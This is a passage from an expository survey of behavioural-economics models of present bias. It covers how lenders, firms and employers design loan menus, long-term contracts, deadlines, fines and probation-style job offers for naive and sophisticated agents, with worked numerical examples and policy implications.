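A naive borrower gets a different offer. She receives $300 and may repay either $173 in period 1 and nothing afterwards, or $100 in period 1 and $200 in period 2. At signing she expects to make the single payment, which would cost her $150 and leave her a gain of $150. In period 1 she compares that cost with the cost of postponing, which is 50 plus half of 200, also $150, so any small extra incentive makes her postpone. The lender then gets its $300 back, and she gains only 300 − 50 − 200 = $50. If she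 had kept to her plan, the lender would have lost $127.

She also borrows $100 more than the sophisticated borrower, although she has no bias toward the present when she signs. Competing lenders maximise the gain she expects, which is c − k(q̂), where q̂ is the single payment in the baseline. Her period-1 self must be willing to postpone, so k(q̂) must be at least k(q) + βk(r). The contract that looks best to her is therefore designed as if the last payment had half its actual cost, which makes that payment twice as large as it should be. This is true for any β-hat above 1/2, so a slightly naive borrower loses as much as a fully naive one.

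Heidhues and Kőszegi see the same pattern in real contracts. Most credit cards charged no interest to a customer who paid the whole balance within about a month, but charged interest on every purchase if she left even $1 unpaid. Before 2008, American lenders sold subprime mortgages to people with weak credit. The payments on many of these mortgages jumped soon after the loan began, and a borrower who refinanced to avoid the jump owed a penalty.

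Their remedy is to ban large penalties for postponing small amounts. In the model, this means that the contract must let the borrower move any amount from period 1 to period 2 at a single interest rate. The sophisticated borrower loses nothing, because a rate of 100 percent exactly offsets her β of 1/2 and she repays equal amounts. The table shows what happens to a fully naive borrower, for whom competing lenders set a rate of about 81 percent. (The rates are this high because β is so low.)

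| Borrower | Receives | Expects to repay | Repays | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, either rule | $200 | $100, then $100 | $100, then $100 | $100 |
| Naive, any menu allowed | $300 | $173, then $0 | $100, then $200 | $50 |
| Fully naive, single interest rate | $223 | $131, then $72 | $106, then $117 | $98 |

The naive borrower still mispredicts her repayments, but a small mistake now costs her little. Heidhues and Kőszegi compare the rule with American regulations of the time. In 2008 the Federal Reserve limited penalties for paying off mortgages early, and the Credit CARD Act of 2009 banned interest on the part of a balance that the customer had already paid. Opponents said that such rules would reduce lending. Lending also falls in the model, but borrowers benefit because they had been borrowing too much.

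The case for the rule is weaker when lenders don't know β, because sophisticated and naive borrowers with the same β-hat then sign the same contract. Sophisticated borrowers repay early on the cheap terms, while naive borrowers pay for delay. Banning the penalty no longer helps everyone, but Heidhues and Kőszegi show that it still raises total welfare if the naive borrowers are not too naive.

### A three-period contract

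The borrower in that model consumes only once. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) let her consume in every period of a contract of any length, and they reach a much more favorable conclusion about her welfare.

In the example, a consumer has a total income of 1 to spread over three periods at an interest rate of zero. Her utility from consuming c in a period is √c, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and she is fully naive. Firms compete to manage her money. If the contract had to fix her consumption in advance, the best one by her preferences at signing would give her 2/3 in the first period and 1/6 in each later period. She would value it at √(3/2), or about 1.22.

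A rival firm can match that value and make a profit. It gives her 8/27 now and lets her choose between two options in period 2:

- The baseline gives her 0 in period 2 and 50/27 in period 3.
- The alternative gives her 8/27 in period 2 and 7/81 in period 3.

At signing she expects to be patient, so she compares utilities of 1.36 for the baseline and 0.84 for the alternative and is sure she will take the baseline. This makes the contract worth 1.22 to her, the same as the rigid one. In period 2 she gives period 3 half weight, so the baseline is worth 0.68 and the alternative 0.69, and she takes the alternative. The firm pays out 8/27 + 8/27 + 7/81 and keeps the rest of her income, about 0.32.

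The menu has to satisfy two constraints, one about what she thinks she will do and one about what she does. Write B for the baseline and A for the alternative. The perceived-choice constraint requires that she expect to choose the baseline:

√c₂(B) + β-hat × √c₃(B) ≥ √c₂(A) + β-hat × √c₃(A).

The incentive constraint requires that she choose the alternative when the time comes:

√c₂(A) + β√c₃(A) ≥ √c₂(B) + β√c₃(B).

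Other firms will undercut a firm earning a profit of 0.32, and competition continues until firms break even on what she actually consumes. The baseline in the resulting contract gives her nothing in period 2, because competing firms can always improve a baseline that gives her something. They can cut her period-2 utility by a small amount ε and raise her period-3 utility by 2ε. Her period-2 self, who gives period 3 half weight, finds the baseline no more attractive than before. Her period-1 self gives both periods half weight and gains ε/2. The firm pays nothing for this, since she won't choose the baseline.

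With c₂(B) = 0 and the incentive constraint holding exactly, ½√c₃(B) equals √c₂(A) + ½√c₃(A). The left side is also what she thinks at signing that the future is worth. Firms trying to attract her therefore maximise

√c₁ + √c₂(A) + ½√c₃(A).

Period 2 now has full weight, and only the last period has half weight. The solution gives her 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 in periods 1, 2 and 3. The corresponding baseline gives her 0 in period 2 and 25/9 in period 3, nearly three times her total income. She thinks the contract is worth 1.5.

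This can be read as a loan if her income arrives in three equal parts of 1/3. She borrows 1/9 in period 1 and plans to hand over all of her income in period 2 in return for a large payout in period 3. In period 2 she borrows another 1/9 instead, and in period 3 she repays 2/9.

This solution does not depend on how naive she is. At signing she gives periods 2 and 3 half weight whatever she believes about her later selves, so β-hat affects only which option she expects to choose. With these numbers, the perceived-choice constraint is β-hat × 5/3 ≥ 2/3 + β-hat × 1/3, which holds whenever β-hat is at least 1/2. A consumer with β-hat = 0.51 therefore gets the same contract as a fully naive one. A sophisticated consumer with β = 1/2 knows that she would take the alternative, so she values the naive consumer's contract at only 1.17 and prefers the rigid one, which she values at 1.22.

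The naive consumer does better than the sophisticated one, judged by her long-run preferences. The sum of √c over the three periods is 1.67 for the naive consumer and 1.63 for the sophisticated one, against a maximum of 1.73 from consuming 1/3 each period. Gottlieb and Zhang point out that learning the full truth about her bias would therefore harm the naive consumer, and that learning only part of it would change nothing.

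### Why the naive consumer's loss shrinks

In a longer contract she makes the same mistake repeatedly. She plans to cut back next period, and when it comes she postpones the cut by one more. Her spending stays smooth until the last period, when she can't postpone any further. The only distortion is that she has too little left at the end, and the last period matters less and less as the contract lengthens. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that her welfare loss goes to zero. (When the contract is about unpleasant effort instead of consumption, the loss persists.)

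The sophisticated consumer's loss does not go to zero as the contract gets longer. She can commit herself to any plan from period 2 onward, but she signs in period 1, when she is already consuming and gives that period double weight, so she consumes too much at the start. In the *Supplement to "Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents"* (2021), Gottlieb and Zhang note that if she signed before consuming anything, as the gym customer does, she would commit herself to the best plan and lose nothing.

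The difference is easy to calculate for √c. Let β = 1/2 and δ = 0.9, and let the interest rate be about 11 percent, so that a time-consistent consumer would spend the same amount every period. The naive consumer also spends a constant amount until the last period, when she has a quarter of it. The sophisticated consumer spends four times as much in the first period as in any other. Their losses, as a share of the highest long-run utility available, are:

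| Periods in the contract | Naive consumer's loss | Sophisticated consumer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| 30 | 0.06% | 3.6% |
| No limit | 0 | 3.5% |

This assumes that firms compete for her. If a single firm makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the waste still vanishes in long contracts, but the firm ends up with much of what she has. In the three-period example, suppose that without a contract she would consume 1/3 each period. The firm can get her to sign while giving her only about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.07, and keep 0.41. Her long-run utility falls from 1.73 to 1.28. Gottlieb and Zhang prove that in long contracts too she ends up worse off than if she had refused, while the firm earns more than it could from a time-consistent customer. They treat this as a question of distribution, since nobody could gain without someone else losing. But people who worry about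 exploitative loans usually worry about this transfer, and a longer contract does not remove it.

Gottlieb and Zhang also let consumers leave a contract whenever a rival offers better terms, as people can with a mortgage or life insurance. In a short contract, this can help a strongly biased consumer, because firms won't lend much to someone who can leave. In a long enough contract, it can help very little, because even a consumer who is committed to the contract loses almost nothing.

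### When the loss does not shrink

The result holds only if firms know β. Suppose a consumer with β = 0.8 signs the contract meant for β = 1/2. In period 2 she values the baseline at 0.8 × 5/3 = 1.33 and the alternative at 0.93, so she takes the baseline. The firm then has to pay her 29/9 in total out of an income of 1. To keep such customers away, firms make the contracts for more biased people less attractive to everyone else, and the people who sign them save too little. Gottlieb and Zhang show that this loss remains however long the contract is. Firms don't need to know β-hat, because all naive consumers with the same β get the same contract.

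The result also fails if the consumer can deal with several firms at once. In the three-period example, she could take the baseline in period 2 and borrow against the 25/9 due in period 3. This would give her 25/9 to spread over the last two periods, compared with 5/9 under the alternative. No firm can afford to offer such a baseline, so every option in a contract must be worth the same amount of money. The contract then works like an ordinary savings account and gives her no commitment. She consumes 2/3 in period 1 and expects to split the remaining 1/3 equally, but consumes 4/15 in period 2 and 1/15 in period 3. Her long-run utility is 1.59, lower than either type gets from an exclusive contract, and the loss doesn't vanish in longer contracts.

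Credit cards are the obvious example, since people can hold several. Gottlieb and Zhang suggest that if welfare losses are common in real credit markets, the standard models may be missing features like these. Heidhues and Kőszegi also assume exclusive contracts, but argue that their borrower's problems would often remain without exclusivity. The original lender can charge a fee for refinancing, as subprime lenders did. Even without a fee, a naive borrower may put off looking for a better loan or refinance into another of the same kind.

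Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023) later showed in a *Corrigendum* that the competitive equilibrium may not exist. The baseline has to promise enough future utility to outweigh the temptation in period 2, and if utility has an upper limit, even unlimited future consumption may not provide enough. A competitor can then beat any contract by shifting still more of the baseline into the future, so no equilibrium exists. The original proof that the loss vanishes assumed bounded utility, the case in which this can happen. Under the corrected theorem, the loss vanishes whenever an equilibrium exists. One always exists if utility is unbounded, as √c is, and one also exists with bounded utility if income is low enough and the interest rate is not too high.

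The correction doesn't affect the three-period example, but it shows how much the argument relies on promises that no firm intends to keep. Customers would not believe a lender that offered them three times their lifetime income. Heidhues and Kőszegi's menus are more realistic, because their lender can promise at most that nothing more will be due in period 2.

### If patience varies at random

In all of these models, the penalty for delay comes from a mistaken forecast. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, show that a similar penalty can arise without one. Their consumer draws a new discount factor each period, which measures how much she values the future. Her preferences are time-consistent in their sense, because she makes a plan for each possible draw and follows it.

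Such a person can look present-biased. Suppose her discount factor is 0.4 three-quarters of the time and 0.9 otherwise. If she chooses between utility of 50 now and 100 next period, she usually takes the 50, since 0.4 × 100 is 40. If she chooses in advance between the same amounts at two later dates, one period apart, she uses the average factor of 0.525 and always prefers the 100.

Chatterjee and Garrett first suppose that the consumer always draws a low discount factor but thinks a high one is possible. Firms then offer nearly the same menu as in Gottlieb and Zhang's model, and the contract approaches the fully naive consumer's as her belief that she will draw the high factor nears certainty. Unlike Gottlieb and Zhang, Chatterjee and Garrett don't think she has a more patient long-run self whose preferences should count, so they measure her welfare by the discount factors she actually draws.

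With a low factor of 1/2 and a high factor of 1, she consumes close to 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9 in the three-period example, as before. If we judge her welfare with a constant factor of 1/2, the best plan is 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21. By this standard she consumes too late, and the loss need not vanish in long contracts. So whether the contract serves her well depends on whether β is a weakness she would like to overcome or simply how much she cares about the future. We can't tell which from her choices under the contract.

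They then suppose that her forecast is correct. At signing, she values consumption more if it follows a patient draw, so firms want to give her more in that case. To stop her from claiming to be patient when she is not, firms give her the extra later than she would like even after a patient draw. An impatient consumer who wants her money early gets less of it. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the discount factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, and what she receives from period 2 onward is worth 3.57 if she is patient and 3.10, or 13 percent less, if she is not.

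Heidhues and Kőszegi had argued that rational borrowers would get the opposite kind of contract, expensive to repay early but cheap to reschedule. Given Chatterjee and Garrett's example, a charge for taking money early is not enough to show that customers are naive, though its size may be better evidence. When customers have correct beliefs and there are many possible discount factors, a small drop in patience leads to a small change in terms. A large penalty for a small delay therefore still seems to require either mistaken beliefs or very few types of customer.

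The policy conclusion also changes if her beliefs are correct. The competitive contract then already gives her the highest expected utility possible when firms must break even and can't observe her patience, so a regulator facing the same limits can't improve on it.

### What borrowers expect

The case for limiting penalties therefore depends on how well borrowers predict their own repayments. Evidence of present bias isn't enough, because sophisticated borrowers are present-biased too. *Present Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing* (2010), a field study, measured people's time preferences in experiments with real payoffs and matched the results to their credit reports and tax returns. Present-biased people were more likely to have card debt and had more of it, after adjusting for income, credit limits and other differences. These results link borrowing to β but provide no evidence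 about β-hat.

Heidhues and Kőszegi cite several studies that bear on the forecast:

- Customers responded too strongly to low introductory rates on credit cards, given how short the introductory period was and how high the rate would be afterwards. This suggests that they ended up borrowing more than they had expected.
- Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman calculated that many households would be better off without a credit card, so the fact that they got one suggests some naivety.
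- Skiba and Tobacman studied payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday. Most borrowers eventually defaulted, but only after paying a lot to keep the loan going. In Skiba and Tobacman's calibrations, only partially naive borrowers would delay default at such a cost.

These studies all date from 2007 or earlier, and they infer people's expectations from their behavior. Payday borrowers who hoped for a better month might also pay to keep a loan going and then default. A more direct test would ask borrowers how likely they are to borrow again and compare each borrower's answer with the lender's records.

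If borrowers predict their own repayment accurately, penalties for delay may work as they intended when they signed, and a ban would gain them little. If they are even slightly too optimistic, Heidhues and Kőszegi's model implies large losses. Their single-interest-rate rule is fairly safe when nobody knows which is true, if lenders can tell borrowers apart, because sophisticated borrowers then do equally well with or without it. If lenders can't, sophisticated borrowers would lose the cheap terms for early repayment that other borrowers' penalties pay for.

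## The long project: deadlines, milestones and the procrastinator

An employer who pays only for finished work can gain when a worker gives up halfway, because the worker has done part of the job without pay. Similarly, a lender whose contract makes it easy to postpone repayment earns more when borrowers do so. Long projects give a present-biased worker many chances to postpone or quit, so the result depends on how the contract divides the work, when it pays and which options it leaves open.

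### Paying at the end or stage by stage

Suppose a job has two stages, one per period, that each take the worker 4 units of effort, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 as before. The employer pays a single sum one period after she finishes. In the second period she weighs 4 units of effort against half the payment, so a payment of 8 is enough to make her finish. In the first period she also counts the second stage's effort at half, so she weighs 4 + 2 = 6 against half the payment. The employer must therefore pay at least 12 for 8 units of effort.

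If the employer instead pays her 4 on the day she completes each stage, the pay immediately offsets her effort, and the whole job costs the employer 8.

The saving comes from paying for each stage as soon as it is done. If the employer pays for each stage one period late, all the pay still lies in the future in the first period, so the total still has to be 12. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) makes the same point about any project that can be done in only one way. If each reward arrives a step after the work, the employer may as well pay the whole sum at the end. Immediate pay also helps only if the agent can enjoy it that day.

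The division of the work matters too. Suppose the stages cost 1 and then 7, and the employer pays 10 one period after the end. A time-consistent worker finishes because the payment of 10 exceeds the total cost of 8. The sophisticated worker sees that in the second period she would compare 7 with half of 10 and quit, so she never starts. The naive worker compares 1 plus half of 7, which is 4.5, with half of 10, which is 5, and starts. In the second period she compares 7 with 5 and quits, so the employer gets the first stage without paying for it.

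A partially naive worker falls for this contract only if her β-hat is at least 0.7, because below that she too expects to quit. The employer would have to offer 14 to get the job finished with one late payment.

Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, worked out the best way to divide a job when a single reward comes at the end. The stages should start small and grow. For β = 1/2, each stage should cost twice as much as the one before, because the worker faces less remaining work as she goes on and can tolerate more effort today. They also considered a population whose values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the job costs c, the reward is r and there are k stages, the best division gets a share (1 − c/r)^(1/k) of them to finish. For a job costing 8, this gives:

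| Stages | Smallest reward that works for β = 1/2 | Share of the population finishing for a reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 20% |
| 2 | 10.67 | 45% |
| 3 | 9.14 | 58% |
| 10 | 8.01 | 85% |

With these divisions nobody wastes effort, because anyone willing to do the first stage is also willing to do the rest. But with stages of 1 and 7, every naive worker with β between 1/3 and 0.7 starts the job and abandons it.

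### When some days are worse than others

In these examples the worker knows in advance how much each stage will cost. *Incentives for Procrastinators* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies a single task whose cost varies from day to day. Each period of delay costs the principal something, but the agent should still wait if the task is unusually costly that day. The principal sees when the agent finishes but not what the task cost the agent. In this model, a principal who knows the distribution of the agent's costs can always get efficient behavior. If only the agent knows the distribution, the principal can still get efficient behavior from a time-consistent agent, but often can't from a procrastinator.

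In an example of the difficulty, each day of delay costs the employer 1. For half the workers, the steady ones, the task costs 24 on any day, so they should do it immediately. For the other half, the variable ones, it costs 1 on a good day and 12 on a bad one, with equal chances. They should wait for a good day, since on a bad day the expected cost of waiting, including the delay, is only 3.

The employer can fine workers for each day of delay, and the workers feel the fine a day later. A fine of 1 makes time-consistent workers behave efficiently. The steady worker compares 24 for doing the task now with 25 for waiting, and does it. On a bad day, the variable worker compares 12 for doing it now with 3 for waiting, and waits.

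Now suppose all the workers are naive, with β = 1/2. With a fine of 1, the steady worker compares 24 today with half of 25 and puts the task off every day. She needs a fine of 24 to do it. But that fine also makes a variable worker do the task on a bad day, because waiting would feel like at least half of 25, which is more than the 12 it takes to do the task that day. An employer who knew which type each worker was could fine the steady worker 24 and the variable worker 1.

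If an employer doesn't know which workers are steady and which are variable, the best it can do with daily fines is to choose a day on which the large fine begins. If the fine begins on the first day, the average loss per worker is 2.25, all of it from variable workers who do the task on a bad day. If it begins on the third day, with no fine before that, the loss falls to 1.56. Steady workers waste two days, but most variable workers have had a good day by then. Waiting until the fourth day raises the loss to 1.78.

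By the third morning, 80 percent of the workers who haven't finished are steady workers, so a harsh fine is then much less likely to fall on someone with a good reason to wait. A deadline is the extreme case of a punishment for delay that increases as time passes. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that the best incentives for procrastinators typically involve such a punishment.

A moderate fine can be worse than none for a naive worker. If the employer charges 20 a day, the steady worker compares 24 with half of 44, or 22, and waits. She makes the same comparison each day and pays 20 each time she waits. An employer who keeps the fines might prefer this to having the task done.

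### Projects as graphs

Economists had mostly modeled procrastination, quitting and deadlines separately. Kleinberg and Oren put them into one framework, the task graph. Points in the graph represent states of progress, and arrows between them represent things the agent can do next, each with a cost. The agent starts at a point s and tries to reach the goal t. Standing at v, a naive agent chooses the next point w that minimises

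c(v, w) + βd(w),

where c(v, w) is the cost of the step and d(w) is the cost of the cheapest route from w to the goal. It takes that step and then calculates again from w. If there is a reward r at the goal, the agent quits when even the smallest of these sums is more than βr.

The agent is naive because, in using d(w), it assumes that its later selves will take the lowest-cost route. In the 2016 paper, Kleinberg and colleagues replace d(w) with the cost of the route that the later selves will actually take, which a sophisticated agent finds by working backwards from the goal. Both papers set δ to 1.

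The 2016 paper illustrates the difference with a report that someone can write on Thursday, Friday or Saturday. It costs 1 on Thursday, c on Friday and c² on Saturday, where c is below 1/β but c² is above it. With β = 1/2 and c = 1.5, the costs are 1, 1.5 and 2.25.

On Thursday, the naive agent compares 1 with half of 1.5 and waits. On Friday, it compares 1.5 with half of 2.25, or 1.125, and waits again, so the report takes 2.25 units of effort. The sophisticated agent knows on Thursday that its Friday self would wait, so it compares 1 with 1.125 and writes the report that day, with the least possible effort.

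If Saturday is not available, both agents wait until Friday and incur a cost of 1.5, just as both workers waited when the chore had only two Saturdays. So a Friday deadline helps the naive agent and hurts the sophisticated one. A Thursday deadline would get the best result from both.

### How bad it can get

These three days are the start of a pattern that can greatly harm a naive agent. Kleinberg and Oren adapted it from the economist George Akerlof's account of putting off sending a parcel day after day for months. The chore that cost 10 percent more each period, with β = 0.9, was a mild case. The cost can grow by any daily factor below 1/β. With β = 1/2 and a factor of 1.9, a task that costs 1 today costs about 613 in ten days, and the naive agent waits all ten. The ratio of the agent's cost to that of the cheapest route grows exponentially with the number of steps.

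They also proved that any task graph in which the naive agent's cost is exponentially higher than the lowest possible cost must contain a large copy of Akerlof's pattern, a chain of days with a way to the goal from each one. Tang and colleagues confirmed a related conjecture in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014). If the graph contains no such pattern with k days, the naive agent's cost is at most (1/β)^(k−2) times the lowest possible cost. For β = 1/2 and k = 5, that limit is 8 times the lowest possible cost.

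A sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than 1/β times that of the cheapest route, however long the project is. The agent can always take the next step on the cheapest route, and it chooses another step only if that looks at least as good when today's cost counts 1/β times as much as later costs. Kleinberg and colleagues apply this argument at each point, working backwards from the goal, to show that the bound stays at 1/β instead of compounding with each step.

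Partial sophistication gives no such protection, because an agent with any β-hat above β can still suffer exponentially large losses, as a fully naive agent can. If the agent is too pessimistic, with β-hat below β, its cost is at most 1/β-hat times the minimum. Overestimating future self-control is therefore much more dangerous than underestimating it.

These are worst cases, and the naive agent sometimes does better. Suppose β = 1/2 and there are two ways to do a job:

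- Do 100 units of work now, followed by a small chore that costs 1 in the next period or 1.9 in the period after that.
- Do nothing now and 201.8 units of work in the next period.

The naive agent expects to do the chore promptly, so starting now seems to cost 100.5 and waiting seems to cost 100.9. It starts, then puts off the chore, and its total cost is 101.9. The sophisticated agent knows it would put off the chore, so starting now seems to cost 100.95. It waits, and its total cost is 201.8. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the gap in such cases can approach a factor of 1/β but can't exceed it.

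When there are rewards to collect and no costs, it is the sophisticated agent who does worse in the worst case, not the naive one. A naive agent always gets at least a share β of the best possible total, but a sophisticated one may get an exponentially small share by taking a small reward early, as in the film example.

The naive agent's worst case also depends on its bias staying the same every day. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, 2016) lets the bias vary randomly from step to step, so a single day of weak bias can end the procrastination. Whether the worst case remains exponential or shrinks to a constant factor depends on how the bias is distributed.

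### Removing options

Adding a reward at the goal can stop an agent from quitting, but it doesn't change a naive agent's route, because every route leads to the same reward. Removing an option can change the route as well as stop the agent from quitting.

In one of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student has three weeks to complete two small projects. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, and β = 1/2. If she is naive, the course goes like this:

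1. In the first week she does nothing and plans to do one project in each of the other weeks, which seems to cost 1 + 4 = 5.
2. In the second week, doing one project now and one later seems to cost 6, and leaving both until the last week seems to cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. She leaves both.
3. In the last week she faces a cost of 9 for a reward that feels like 8, and she drops out.

If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, the naive student finishes the course. The deadline also lowers the value she must place on passing to stay in the course, from 18 to 12. A sophisticated student needs no deadline here. She knows she would drop out if she left both projects to the last week, so she does one in the second week.

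A deadline can motivate an agent even where extra money works very badly. In *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016), Alice will get €1 for washing the family car. The car gets dirtier each day, so washing it on day i costs her i/50, and her β is 1/3. She always plans to wash it tomorrow, and on day 50 she gives up. If the deadline is day 16, on that day she faces a cost of 0.32 and a reward she values at 0.33, so she washes the car. Without a deadline, extra money only makes her procrastinate for longer. If she has 100 days, the family must offer €6 to get the car washed, and she does it on the last day.

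These deadlines come from an instructor or a parent, though people with some sophistication also set deadlines for themselves.

Choosing which options to remove is harder than these examples suggest. Leaving a sophisticated agent only one route always allows the smallest reward, and a computer can find that route quickly. A naive agent may need an option that it will never use. Suppose β = 1/2, the reward is 16, and the first stage of a project costs 3. The agent can then finish either in one stage costing 9 or in two stages costing 4 and then 7.

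- With only the single stage of 9, a naive agent starts, since 3 + 4.5 is less than 8, but then quits because 9 is more than 8.
- With only the two stages of 4 and 7, it never starts, because 3 + 5.5 is more than 8.
- With both options, it starts because it expects to do the single stage of 9. It then prefers the stages of 4 and 7, which seem to cost 7.5, and it finishes.

The agent puts in 14 units of effort for a reward of 16, so by its long-run preferences it gains from the mistake. A sophisticated agent offered both options foresees that it would take the longer route and doesn't start. Kleinberg and Oren compare the naive agent to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert player, never puts in the work for that, and still enjoys being an amateur. They accept that a designer could also use such an option to deceive.

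If P and NP differ, as is widely conjectured, no fast method can always find the best options to remove for a naive agent. Albers and Kraft showed that, under the same conjecture, no fast method can even guarantee a reward within a factor of √n/3 of the smallest possible, where n is the number of points in the graph. For a project with 900 points, that factor is 10. *Time-inconsistent Planning* (2019), by other researchers, shows that the problem stays hard even if the designer wants a project with only one point at which the agent has a choice.

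### Rewards along the way

An employer who can't remove options may still be able to place rewards at intermediate points. Rewards that arrive a step after the work can steer an agent away from a bad branch by making the good branch more attractive. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, for sophisticated agents, this never works better than removing the bad branch and in some projects needs almost twice as much reward.

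A designer can offer a naive agent a reward that the agent will never collect. Albers and Kraft describe a family that wants only a clean car but offers Alice €10 if she first washes the car, at a cost of 1, and then cleans her very untidy room, at a cost of 6. With β = 1/3, the two jobs seem to cost 3 and the reward seems worth 3.33, so she washes the car. She then faces a cost of 6 for a reward that still seems worth 3.33, so she stops. The earlier contract with stages of 1 and 7 fails in the same way, but here the designer intends the failure.

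Sophisticated agents can't be exploited like this, but they can respond strangely to a larger reward. In another example from the 2016 paper, the agent has β = 1/2 and must first do a stage costing 3. It can then finish immediately at a cost of 3, or wait a period and finish at a cost of 5.

A reward of 9 gets the project done. The agent knows that it would never accept a cost of 5 for a reward that feels like 4.5, so it would have to finish promptly. At the start, the project then has an apparent cost of 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, which the reward just covers. With a reward of 10, the cost of 5 becomes acceptable. The agent foresees that it would wait, which raises the apparent cost at the start to 5.5, and it refuses to start because the reward feels like only 5. At 11 it starts again and finishes late. An employer who raises the reward from 9 to 10 therefore loses the worker, because the higher reward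 makes finishing late acceptable and so removes the later self's reason not to delay.

### Penalties that nobody pays

A fine is milder than a ban, but a large enough fine has the same effect. In *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017), the designer can raise the cost of any step for a naive agent. In the course example, a fine slightly above 0.5 for ending the second week without a project has the same effect as the deadline, since it makes waiting seem more costly than the cost of 6 for doing one project now. The student does the project and never pays the fine.

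Albers and Kraft prove that if some system of fines could make the agent follow a given route, the designer can keep the agent on it by putting a small fine on every step that leaves the route, just enough to make leaving less attractive. The agent stays on the route and pays no fines, and the required reward is almost as low as with any other system of fines. Finding the best route remains a hard problem, but they give a fast method that needs at most twice the smallest possible reward, a much better guarantee than any available for removing options.

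Fines can also reduce the required reward by up to a factor of 1/β compared with bans, but in the example that shows this, they leave the agent worse off. With β = 1/2, a project consists of 1,600 steps costing 0.005 each, or 8 in total. At any point the agent can take a shortcut that costs 2 in the next period. If the designer can only ban options, the smallest reward that works is 4, and the agent can take the shortcut and gain 2.

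Suppose the designer instead charges 0.1 for entering the shortcut and offers a reward of 2.2. To the agent, entering now seems to cost 1.1, while taking one tiny step and entering next time seems to cost 1.055, so it takes the step. It keeps making this choice, planning each time to enter the shortcut next, until it is near the end. It finishes all 1,600 steps, spending 8 units of effort for a reward of 2.2.

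Albers and Kraft measure efficiency by the reward the designer must offer. The scheme with the lower reward turns a gain of 2 into a loss of 5.8 when judged by the agent's long-run preferences. The fine works because it makes the shortcut slightly unattractive today but leaves it available as a plan for tomorrow. A sophisticated agent would foresee the whole path and refuse the project at that reward.

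## The job contract that promises a future the worker never chooses

In the last example, a naive agent worked through 1,600 small steps because it always planned to take the shortcut next time. An employer can keep a worker in an underpaid job the same way, by offering a career that she always plans to start next period. Englmaier, Fahn and Schwarz (2017), in *Long-Term Employment Relations When Agents Are Present Biased*, call the planned career the virtual contract and the terms she accepts each period the real contract. These correspond to the baseline and alternative options in a loan, but the worker faces the choice again every period she stays.

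### How the promise lowers her pay

In this model the employer sees how hard the worker works and can pay her the same day, so present bias alone does no harm. Suppose she produces 100 a period at an effort cost of 50. Her outside option is another job that would leave her with 30 after effort, and the employer's outside option is to earn nothing. If the employer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it pays a sophisticated worker 80, which covers her effort and matches her outside option, and keeps 20. A time-consistent worker gets the same contract.

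Now suppose she is fully naive, with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.8. The employer commits itself to a menu for the whole relationship, though she remains free to leave:

| Terms | Pay | After effort | Compared with 30 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real contract, any period | 64 | 14 | −16 |
| Virtual contract, first period | 40 | −10 | −40 |
| Virtual contract, every later period | 100 | 50 | +20 |

Her reasoning goes like this:

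1. If she starts the career next period, she will lose 40 then and gain 20 in every period after that. Seen from next period with no present bias, the gains are worth 80, so the career is worth 40.
2. Today, that 40 is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 40 = 16. She is therefore willing to accept 16 less than her outside option for one period while she waits to start.
3. When the next period arrives, the loss of 40 is immediate and the later gains of 80 count for only 40. Starting the career now looks no better than waiting one more period, so any small extra incentive makes her wait.

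She goes through the same steps every period. She ends up with 14 instead of 30, and the employer earns 36 instead of 20.

Englmaier and colleagues call the bad first period a probation phase. It may consist of low pay or extra work, such as a difficult assignment or a stay abroad, and its only purpose is to stop the worker from taking the career. The employer can escape its promises by going bankrupt, so she believes an offer only if honoring it would leave the employer at least as well off as closing down. The promised pay of 100 is the most she would believe, because it is everything she produces. Without this limit, the employer would always want to promise more, so there would be no best contract.

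Her loss per period is

β(1 − β) × δ²/(1 − δ) × S,

where S is the surplus, meaning output minus effort and both outside options (20 here). The loss is largest at β = 1/2. A worker with β near 0 hardly values the promise at all. If β is near 1, the probation has to wipe out almost the whole value of the career to put her off, so little is left to lure her with.

The formula doesn't contain β-hat, so a partially naive worker gets the same menu as a fully naive one, as with the loans. She may revise her forecast after noticing that she keeps failing to start, but the contract changes only if she learns her true β. The result also doesn't require her to be impatient about money. If her bias is weaker for pay than for effort, as experiments suggest, the high promised pay looks even better to her and the employer can take more from her.

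### Protections that don't protect

The worker's losses depend on how good the promised career looks, so measures that make the promise more credible can hurt her. Suppose a law makes dismissing her cost the employer the equivalent of 10 a period. She then believes a promise of up to 110, the surplus rises to 30, and her actual pay falls from 64 to 56. The model leaves out the main benefit of such laws, because no one in it ever loses a job.

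A ban on negative pay, known as limited liability, doesn't help her either. With δ = 0.95, the promise is so attractive that the employer could charge her about 10 a period to work. Under the ban, the employer pays her nothing and demands more work, raising her effort cost to 60.25. If the cost of effort rises with the square of output, she then produces 109.8 instead of 100. The extra effort costs more than it yields, and the employer bears the loss. She is exactly as badly off as without the ban. A naive worker may thus work harder than a time-consistent one while still putting off the career.

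Subsidizing career development fails for a similar reason, because the employer can make the probation harder by the same amount.

A better job elsewhere reduces the worker's loss. If her outside option rises from 30 to 40, she ends up with 32 instead of 14, because the surplus that the employer can promise also shrinks. Bargaining power helps too, but it eliminates the loss only if she has all of it. If her outside option is 30 and she and the employer agree to split the surplus equally, she should get 10 more than her outside option, but she actually gets 2 more.

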